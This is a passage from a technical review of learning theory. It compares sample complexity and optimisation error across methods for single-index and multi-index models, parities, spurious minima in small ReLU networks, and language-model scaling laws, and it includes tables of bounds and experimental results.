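For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the total is about a million samples. The first doubling of the overlap, from 0.032 to 0.063, uses 750,000 of them, and the last, from 0.5 to 1, uses about 3,000.

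*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced this use of the information exponent and proved the sample sizes. Up to logarithmic factors, one pass needs d samples for k = 1 and k = 2, and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. The theorem assumes that the initial overlap is positive, as it is for half of all random starts. For odd k, a start with negative overlap drifts towards ρ = 0. The matching lower bound for k ≥ 3 also assumes fairly small steps. For larger steps, the paper's argument rules out success only below about d^(k/2) samples.

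Their simulations with d = 3,000 show the same imbalance. With the link z³ − 3z and 90 million samples, training used nearly all the data to reach a noticeable overlap. From a start at ρ = 0.5, runs with 1.5 million samples converged quickly, much as they did for the link z².

The optimisation error can therefore be far larger than the errors that the maximum likelihood theorems bound. For example, with k = 3, d = 1,000, n = 100,000 samples, noise of variance 1 and a link scaled to variance 1, the global maximiser has a squared error of about d/n = 0.01. After one pass, gradient descent typically still has an overlap near zero and a squared error of about 2.

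### Methods that use only correlations

One could blame this on a poor choice of algorithm, so theorists also study whole families of methods. The gradient of the squared loss contains the labels only through averages of Y times some function of X. A correlational statistical query asks for such an average and receives an answer that is correct to within a tolerance τ. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove a lower bound for every method that learns from such queries. The idea has three steps:

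1. Draw many candidate directions at random. Two of them typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, so the corresponding target functions have a correlation of about d^(−k/2).
2. Functions that are so nearly uncorrelated cannot all correlate with the same query. For a typical candidate the correlation is at most about the square root of that figure, d^(−k/4).
3. If τ is larger than this, the answer "zero" is within the tolerance for nearly every candidate. Each query then rules out very few of them, and the method needs an enormous number of queries.

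An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n. Setting τ = 1/√n turns the bound into n ≥ d^(k/2), or about 32,000 samples for k = 3 and d = 1,000. Damian and colleagues note that this conversion is only heuristic, because the oracle's errors may be adversarial while sampling errors are random.

The smoothing method of Damian and colleagues reduces the required sample size from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2). It replaces the loss at w with its average over directions around w, each at distance r from w before rescaling. The noise in a sample's gradient varies across these directions, so averaging cancels most of it while keeping enough of the signal. The required sample size becomes d^(k−1)/r^(2k−4), and r can be as large as d^(1/4) (5.6 in the example), which gives d^(k/2).

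| Method | Samples | k = 3, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 1,000 |
| One pass on the smoothed loss | d^(k/2) | 32,000 |
| One pass on the ordinary loss | d^(k−1) | 1,000,000 |
| Kernel regime, polynomial link of degree k | d^k | 1,000,000,000 |

The figures ignore constants and logarithms.

### Transformed labels and reused samples

A method that does more with the labels than average them can need far less data. Suppose Y = z³ − 3z without noise, where z = w₀·X. Since z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², the label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, and it is below −2 exactly when z is below −2. Replacing each label with +1 if it is above 2, −1 if it is below −2, and 0 otherwise gives a new label that is positively correlated with z, so its information exponent is 1.

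Averaging the new label times X over the sample gives a vector of length 0.108 along w₀, plus noise. With 10,000 samples and d = 1,000, the noise has length about 0.067, so the overlap with w₀ is about 0.85, although only about 455 samples have a nonzero label.

The generative exponent k* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that k* is 2 for even polynomial links and 1 for all other polynomial links. Adding Gaussian noise to the labels weakens the signal but does not change k*. For He₄ at d = 1,000, the information exponent of 4 gives a sample size of d³ = 10⁹ for one-pass gradient training, while the generative exponent of 2 allows a sample size of order d.

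Gradient descent can transform labels without being told to, if it uses the same sample twice. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one unit s(w·x) that starts at w = 0:

- The first step on a sample (X, Y) moves w to η·s′(0)·Y·X.
- On the same X, the unit's input is now η·s′(0)·Y·|X|². Since |X|² is about d, a step size of order 1/d makes this a constant times Y.
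- The second gradient is therefore proportional to Y·s′(constant·Y)·X, in which the label appears nonlinearly. If s′ contains a squared term, the gradient contains Y³X.

For Y = z³ − 3z, the average of Y·z is 0 but the average of Y³·z is 324, so the second step has a signal that the first lacks. On a fresh sample the unit's input would be only about 1/√d, and the label would enter almost linearly.

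*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice beats the limits set by the information exponent for a broad class of targets, although symmetric functions remain difficult. That result guarantees a non-trivial overlap, but not accurate prediction. Lee and colleagues prove that a small two-layer network reaches a vanishing prediction error for every polynomial link with d samples, up to logarithmic factors. This refuted a conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors that stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss needs at least d^(k/2) samples, even when it reuses data. For general links with k* ≥ 2, Lee and colleagues' bound is d^(k*−1).

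Unlike the usual algorithm, the one in the theorem trains the hidden layer before the output layer and gives each unit its own polynomial activation function. But Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units on the link He₃. After 16,384 steps on a single batch, it reached a low test error with a sample size roughly proportional to d, while one-pass training achieved no useful overlap with samples of order d².

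The constants can still be large. In the example with d = 1,000, averaging Y³X takes about 110,000 samples to reach an overlap of 0.7, because a few very large labels dominate the average. Using the thresholded labels instead takes about 3,900.

### Links that stay hard

No transformation of the labels helps much if a label gives almost no information about z. For example, consider h(z) = z²·e^(−z²). The label is the same for z and −z, so it gives no information about the sign. The average of z² given the label is also always 1, the same as its average without the label. This is because each label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above, with probabilities inversely proportional to their distances from 1. The label 0.303, for instance, comes from z² = 0.5 with probability 0.60 and from z² = 1.756 with probability 0.40. The generative exponent is therefore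 greater than 3, and it equals 4.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that all methods based on statistical queries, even ones that use nonlinear functions of the label, need about d^(k*/2) samples. With k* = 4 and d = 1,000, that is a million samples, while exhaustive search needs on the order of 1,000. They construct smooth links with every possible k*. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm, not a neural network, that matches the bound. It transforms the labels and then computes an eigenvector or an average that points roughly along w₀.

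Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a qualified yes to the question in their title, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* Their gradient method trains a two-layer network to find w₀ with about d^(k*/2) samples for every k* ≥ 2, up to logarithmic factors, and about d samples for k* = 1. They calculate that plain minibatch training would need d^(k*−1) samples, which is a billion for k* = 4 and d = 1,000.

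The method reaches the limit by changing plain training in three ways. First, it uses a specially designed loss that transforms the labels. Second, its activation function is a Hermite polynomial of degree k*, which requires knowing k* but not the link. Third, at every step it averages the gradient over many random perturbations of each unit's weights, much like smoothing. With k* = 4 and d = 1,000, it uses about 30 million perturbations per unit and about 3 × 10¹³ single-sample gradients in total, ignoring logarithms. The theorem therefore shows that gradient methods can reach the limit, but not that standard training does.

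Knowing more about w₀ reduces the number of samples needed. If only s of its coordinates are non-zero, with s well below √d, a version adapted to this sparsity needs about s^(k*) samples. With 10 non-zero coordinates out of 1,000 and k* = 4, that is about 10,000 samples instead of a million.

Such hard links may be rare in practice. In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) describe most links with k* above 2 as fine-tuned, because a small perturbation usually makes them easier. They consider it more natural to divide links by symmetry. Links without symmetry typically have k* = 1, and even links typically have k* = 2.

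### Strong noise

Defilippis and colleagues show that a large gap can arise even when k* = 2, if the labels are very noisy. Their model is

Y = √λ·h(w₀·X) + ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise of variance 1, h is even, and the signal-to-noise ratio λ is small. The noise sensitivity exponent b is the smallest whole number for which the average of h(z)^b·(z² − 1) is not zero. It is 1 for z² − 1 and 2 for He₄.

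The definition reflects how much of the link remains after the noise is added. A transformation of the label can use the label's powers, and the b-th power contains the term λ^(b/2)·h^b, so the signal about z² − 1 has a strength of about λ^(b/2). The number of samples needed to detect a signal is proportional to one over its squared strength.

In principle, about 1/λ samples per dimension are enough to find a non-trivial overlap with w₀, whatever b is. The best known efficient method, approximate message passing, needs about λ^(−b) samples per dimension. It repeatedly updates an estimate of w₀ by passing it through the data matrix, and it is optimal among iterative methods of this type. For He₄ with λ = 0.01 and d = 1,000, about 100,000 samples are enough in principle, while approximate message passing needs about 10 million.

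Defilippis and colleagues find that every polynomial of degree below 20 has b ≤ 2, but b can be arbitrarily large for polynomials of higher degree. Polynomial links need only about d samples when the link and noise level are fixed, but the factor multiplying d can grow quickly with the noise.

### Several hidden directions

In a multi-index model, the response depends on p directions instead of one. A sum of p units is a simple case:

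Y = (h(w₁·X) + … + h(w_p·X))/√p + noise.

When a method looks for one of the p units, the sum of the others acts like Gaussian noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/p. For an even link h, Defilippis and colleagues prove that approximate message passing needs about p^b samples per dimension to tell the units apart, in the limit of large p. They calculate that the best estimator needs only about p, using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. With p = 10, b = 2 and d = 1,000, approximate message passing would need about 100,000 samples and the best estimator about 10,000. Their results for links that are not even also rely on these non-rigorous methods.

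Learning one direction can also help a network find the next. An example is the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the components of X along three hidden directions. The product z₁z₂ has degree 2, so its gradient is weak at a random start. But the linear term z₁ soon gives a unit a large overlap with the first direction. For such a unit, z₁z₂ acts as a linear signal about the second direction. Once the unit also overlaps with the second direction, z₁z₂z₃ acts as a linear signal about the third. Abbe and co-authors call such functions staircases.

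The leap is the largest number of new factors that training has to find at once. It is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ and 3 for z₁z₂z₃ alone. In some settings, one-pass training needs about d^(leap−1) samples when the leap is at least 3, so the leap takes the place of the information exponent. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* shows that this limit also disappears for many targets when training uses each batch twice.

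Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi prove that one large gradient step on the hidden layer, followed by training of the output layer, needs about d²r + d·r^q samples to learn a polynomial of degree q in r hidden directions, where d is the input dimension. The polynomial's average matrix of second derivatives must have rank r, so that every hidden direction can be detected at degree 2. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and q = 4, the method needs about two million samples, compared with d⁴ = 10¹² in the kernel regime.

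### Parities

Parities give no such intermediate help. Let the inputs be d random signs, each +1 or −1, and let the label be the product of j of them. Any smaller group of the relevant signs is uncorrelated with the label, so there is no first step to build on. Transforming the label doesn't help either, because the label takes only two values, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

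With d = 1,000 and j = 3 there are about 166 million triples. A wrong triple matches a random label half the time, so 40 noiseless labels almost always rule out all the wrong ones. Query methods are at a disadvantage because different parities are exactly uncorrelated. If a query's average square is 1, its squared correlations with the parities of all the triples add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, which corresponds to 10,000 samples, a single query can detect at most 10,000 triples, so a method needs at least about 16,600 queries to cover them all.

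That is feasible, and so is checking all the triples one by one. But if j grows in proportion to d, the number of possible products and the number of queries are both exponential in d. Without label noise, the problem can still be solved easily with linear algebra. If −1 is written as the bit 1 and +1 as the bit 0, the label is a sum of input bits modulo 2, and solving linear equations finds the relevant inputs from slightly more than d samples, though a single wrong label can make this method fail.

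### Limits on restricted methods and on all efficient algorithms

Each lower bound in this section holds for a particular class of methods, and for most of these bounds, a method outside the class does better.

| Lower bound | Methods it covers | What does better |
|---|---|---|
| d^(k−1) samples | One-pass gradient descent with small steps | Smoothing the loss |
| d^(k/2) samples | Correlational queries with adversarial errors | Reusing samples, transforming labels |
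| d^(k*/2) samples | All statistical queries with adversarial errors | Lattice methods, for some links without noise |
| λ^(−b) samples per dimension | Approximate message passing and similar iterations | No known efficient method |

Nobody has proved such a bound for all polynomial-time algorithms. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a direction that fits the sample. P ≠ NP is not known to imply the bound, because it concerns worst-case inputs and the data here are random.

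The main evidence for a general limit comes from the low-degree conjecture, which concerns distinguishing data with a hidden direction from data whose labels are independent of the inputs. Roughly, it states that if no polynomial in the data of degree a little above log d can do this, then no polynomial-time algorithm can. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that such polynomials fail below about d^(k*/2) samples. If the conjecture holds, all polynomial-time algorithms fail below that threshold too.

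Statistical-query bounds are weaker evidence, because they can be too pessimistic. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, give the example of recovering a hidden direction from noisy arrays with four indices, each running from 1 to d. For symmetric arrays, query methods with polynomially many queries need about d³ samples, while an efficient method based on eigenvectors or similar matrix computations succeeds with about d². Unlike the matrix method, query methods must tolerate adversarial errors. But for single-index models, the algorithm of Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues needs d^(k*/2) samples (for k* ≥ 2), so the query bound is not too pessimistic there.

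Lattice methods are another kind of exception. They search for short whole-number combinations of the data, and for some periodic links without label noise they find w₀ with fewer samples than the query bound requires. The low-degree conjecture covers only problems that are robust to some noise, so it doesn't apply to these cases. With noise, periodic links may be much harder. Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna proved in 2021 that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the direction of a certain noisy periodic neuron from any number of samples.

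## What experiments show about the gap

The lower bounds for single-index models apply to targets that theorists chose because they are hard to find. How far training falls short on other problems has to be measured. This is difficult because the optimisation error is the difference between the trained network's loss and the loss at the global optimum, and experimenters can usually observe only the first.

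### Measuring the distance to an unknown optimum

The training loss of any network in the class is an upper bound on the smallest possible loss, so a run that ends above that bound has an optimisation error at least as large as the difference. Restarts are an easy way to find such bounds. If one of twenty starts ends at a loss of 0.98 and the others end at 1.02, the other nineteen have an optimisation error of at least 0.04, but the error of the best run remains unknown.

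When the data are generated from a known network, that network's training loss is an upper bound on the global minimum, and the bound doesn't depend on the results of any training run. If the known network has a training loss of 0.99 on a noisy sample, a trained network with a loss of 1.03 is at least 0.04 above the global minimum. Without label noise the known network has a loss of zero, so the training loss of any other network is exactly its optimisation error.

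Finding an upper bound on the optimisation error requires a solver that can certify its answer. For a network with one hidden layer and weight decay, the convex problem described earlier has the same minimum as the network's objective. Twenty observations of two inputs and a constant have at most 382 activation patterns, so the convex problem has about 2,300 variables and is easy to solve in full. The number of patterns grows too fast for this approach to work at the sample sizes where convergence rates matter.

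One can also train at several sample sizes and compare the error on new data with the predicted rate. If the error stops falling as the sample grows, gradient training may be falling short of the global optimum, but a network that is too small also causes a plateau.

### Bad minima in small networks

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran an experiment in which optimisation error is the only error. The target is a sum of up to 20 ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the trained network has the same form. The expected squared error has a formula for Gaussian inputs, so they needed no sample. For each network size, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts until the gradient was nearly zero.

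A tiny gradient does not prove that a point is close to a minimum, so they added a computer-assisted proof. At each suspicious endpoint, they bounded the gradient, the smallest curvature and the third derivatives in exact arithmetic. If these bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, a local minimum lies inside the sphere.

| Neurons in the target | Bad minima, same number trained | Bad minima, one extra neuron |
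|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | Not tested |

With fewer than six neurons, every run appeared to reach the global minimum. No run ended in a bad minimum when the network had two or more extra neurons and at most 20 in total.

At 20 neurons, the bad minima have an average squared error of 0.066, only about 1% of the target's variance of 6.8. But with enough data, this is larger than the statistical error. The network has 400 weights, so with noise of variance 1 its statistical error is about 400/n, which falls below 0.066 at roughly 6,000 observations. Beyond that, more data would hardly help a run stuck in a bad minimum. Restarts would help, but many may be needed, since ten starts all fail with probability 0.54 and fifty with probability 0.05.

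Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain where these minima come from. In each one, some neurons point away from their targets, and the remaining neurons tilt to compensate until the gradient is zero. For example, in the bad minimum with six neurons, one neuron has a component of −0.60 along its own target instead of the correct 1, and the other five each have a component of 0.31 along that target. The number of misdirected neurons determines the loss, so the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs with 17 target neurons clustered at a few separate values. With 19 trained neurons, nearly all the final losses were close to zero.

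Extra neurons make bad minima rarer but do not always eliminate them. Huang and colleagues find that some families of bad minima with several misdirected neurons can persist. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves the stronger result that, when the weight vectors lie in a plane and the output weights are positive, a bad local minimum exists for every number of trained neurons from three up. The proof constructs this minimum by splitting one neuron into several that point the same way, which leaves the function unchanged and keeps the point a local minimum.

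*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows the benefit of width in a small experiment with 100 observations from a target network with five neurons and five inputs. A trained network of five neurons missed the global optimum and overfitted, while one of 100 neurons recovered the true function well, with almost equal training and test losses.

### A plateau in a 2026 simulation

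Kohler and colleagues tested their randomly pruned network on a problem with a single input between −1 and 1. They compared it with ordinary fully connected networks and a smoothing spline, a standard method for one-input problems. The table gives the median squared error over 50 simulated samples at noise level 0.5.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 |
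| One hidden layer | 0.0194 | 0.0181 | 0.0179 |
| Three hidden layers | 0.0045 | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |
| Five hidden layers | 0.0044 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0035 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 |

The error of the network with one hidden layer stays near 0.018. Doubling the noise level leaves it at 0.0178 for n = 400, so statistical error is not the cause. The true function varies little: its variance under the input distribution is about 0.023, and the best straight line has a squared error of about 0.020. With four times as much data, the network was still only slightly better than a straight line.

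Approximation error is an unlikely explanation, because the networks had between 10 and 200 logistic neurons and a handful of steep ones can reproduce the function's one jump and one hump. Steep neurons were hard to reach in training because the weights started small and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each step, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the longest run, 5,000 steps, could move a weight by about 5, and a logistic neuron with a weight of 5 takes most of a unit of x to switch on. The pruned network already had steep neurons when training began, with some first-layer weights of 50 or more. Deeper networks can produce steep changes by multiplying moderate slopes from layer to layer.

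The plateau is therefore probably an optimisation error, caused by too little training rather than a bad minimum. The simulation results include no training losses, so this is an inference. Training for longer, or comparing the network's training loss with the true function's loss on the same sample, would show whether it is correct.

The smoothness theorem also does not cover the test function, which jumps from 1.125 to 0.625 at x = −0.5 and so is not β-smooth for any β. A method that averages over windows of width h has an error of order h from the jump and of order 1/(nh) from the noise. Balancing the two gives an error of order n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves the error. The pruned network and the spline improved 2.2-fold, close to the predicted twofold, and the network with five hidden layers improved 3.1-fold. This fits the earlier observation that the pruned network mainly fits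 its output weights, while a deep network can adapt its features to the jump. But three sample sizes and one function are weak evidence for a rate.

Training longer did not always help. At noise level 1 and n = 100, the pruned network's median error was 0.0095 when the step sizes added up to 0.1, 0.0065 at 0.5, and 0.0086 at the theorem's value of 1. The network was also far narrower than the theorem requires.

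### Trained networks against approximation theory

Approximation theorems show that small networks can approximate smooth functions very accurately. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested whether training finds such networks. They fitted fully connected ReLU networks to at most about 1,000 exact function values. For comparison, they used compressed sensing, which approximates the function by a weighted sum of about 3,000 polynomials and finds the weights, most of them close to zero, by convex optimisation.

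| Target | Best trained networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, 8 inputs | 3 digits | Nearly 8 digits |
| Less smooth, 8 inputs | Error of about 0.004 | Error of about 0.02 |
| Step across a slanted plane, 2 or 4 inputs | At most 2 digits | Does not converge |

Most of the networks had far more parameters than samples and the labels were exact, so their smallest possible loss was essentially zero and their training loss was the optimisation error. This error depended heavily on the optimiser. For a ten-layer network trained on 750 values of a function of one input, all 20 runs with Adam brought the loss below 5 × 10⁻⁷ within 14,000 passes through the data. No run with stochastic gradient descent at a constant step size did so in 50,000 passes.

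The three-digit ceiling partly reflects this stopping rule, since a mean squared loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ means a typical error of 0.0007 at the sample points, or about three digits of accuracy. But Adcock and Dexter also trained some networks in double precision to a loss of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, a typical error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ at the sample points, and these seldom got past four digits elsewhere. Optimisation error was negligible in those runs, so the remaining error arose because training had found networks that fit the samples almost perfectly but were less accurate between them. One 20-layer network met the single-precision tolerance and still had a spike between the sample points.

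An accurate network for the step function is easy to write down. The ramp (σ(x) − σ(x − ε))/ε differs from the step only on an interval of length ε, so its root-mean-square error is of order √ε. An error of 0.01 requires weights of about 10,000. The trained weights stayed far below that size. Adcock and Dexter attribute this to small initial weights and a shrinking learning rate.

A specially designed network and loss can provably match compressed sensing. That network imitates the polynomials used in compressed sensing, so it does badly wherever they do, including on the step function, which ordinary networks handle to some extent.

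### Width and the source of an error

The width experiment of Jiao and colleagues, described earlier, has a known exact solution, cos(πx₁) + cos(πx₂), so its errors can be measured. They computed the loss on a fixed grid of 16,896 points instead of a random sample and trained every network for 10,000 Adam steps. Increasing the number of parameters 785-fold cut the error from 1.34% to 0.10% and hardly changed the largest second derivatives of the fitted functions, so the extra parameters did not make the solutions rougher.

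A second experiment used plain gradient descent to train sums of small tanh subnetworks on an equation in one dimension. The median error fell from 4.3% with 8 subnetworks to 0.11% with 512, and the inner weights moved less from their starting values as the number of subnetworks grew. The regression theorem for parallel ReLU networks requires far more subnetworks than this experiment used.

Neither experiment separates approximation from optimisation, because a wider network can represent more and is also easier to train. The same ambiguity arises when the error stops falling as the sample size grows. *IV-Net* (2026) trains a network to solve differential equations and reaches an error of about 2% with 500 samples. The error then levels off as samples are added, which the paper attributes to the need for the network to grow with the data. Even if a wider network removed the plateau, the improvement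 could come from better approximation or easier optimisation. Training the original network from many starting points, or from a shrunken copy of the wide one, would be more informative.

### Scaling exponents of language models

The largest body of measurements concerns language models, whose training loss is a negative log-likelihood. The standard formula, which Hoffmann and others published in 2022 and which people call the Chinchilla law, gives the loss on new text as

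E + A·N^(−a) + B·n^(−b),

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no model can beat. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that researchers fit it to many small runs in order to predict a large one. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), 117 models trained on code follow the general pattern, with a loss that falls smoothly in n at every model size.

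The exponent b is the counterpart of the rates in this report's theorems, but its measured value varies widely.

| Measurement | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the last term |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, sizes fitted together | 0.37 | 6.6 times |
| Chinchilla runs, each size fitted separately | 0.41 on average | 5.4 times |
| Cosmopedia text | 0.87 | 2.2 times |
| TinyStories, predicted from text statistics | 0.18 | 43 times |

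The first two rows come from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which refitted 245 of the original runs. The separate fits mostly gave exponents between 0.3 and 0.6. The third row is from *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026).

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes a purely statistical explanation for the last row. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the gap between the uncertainty about the next token given k earlier tokens and its limit shrinks as k^(−0.325). Correlations at distance k become detectable only after about k^1.76 training tokens. With n training tokens, a model can therefore use a context of about n^(1/1.76) tokens, which leaves an excess loss of order n^(−0.325/1.76) = n^(−0.18). The loss curves of a transformer of fixed size were consistent with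 this prediction.

Such agreement does not isolate the statistical error, because a measured exponent combines all three errors. When each model size has its own fit, the floor includes the approximation error for that size. A joint fit assumes that the effects of model size and data add up, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that flexible regression methods predicted held-out runs better than this formula. The fit also depends on how the runs cover model size and data. For Wikipedia text, the fitted coefficient A was 4.3 million for one design and 239 for another.

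The formula reflects optimisation error because it assumes that training uses each token once, so more data also means more training steps. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, trying a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each combination of model size and token count. The best batch size grew as n^0.46, where n is the number of training tokens. Even at the best batch size, ten times the data meant about 3.5 times as many steps.

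They also measured how much the loss drops when the learning rate shrinks over the last fifth of training. The drop varied with model size, data, learning rate and batch size, and was generally larger for high learning rates and small batches, where the updates are noisier. Two teams with the same model and data can therefore get different losses, and different exponents, because they trained differently. Repeating the same tokens adds steps without adding data, so it partly separates the effect of more training from the effect of more data. Any improvement from repetition must come from the further training, but it doesn't show how far the model remains from the global maximiser.
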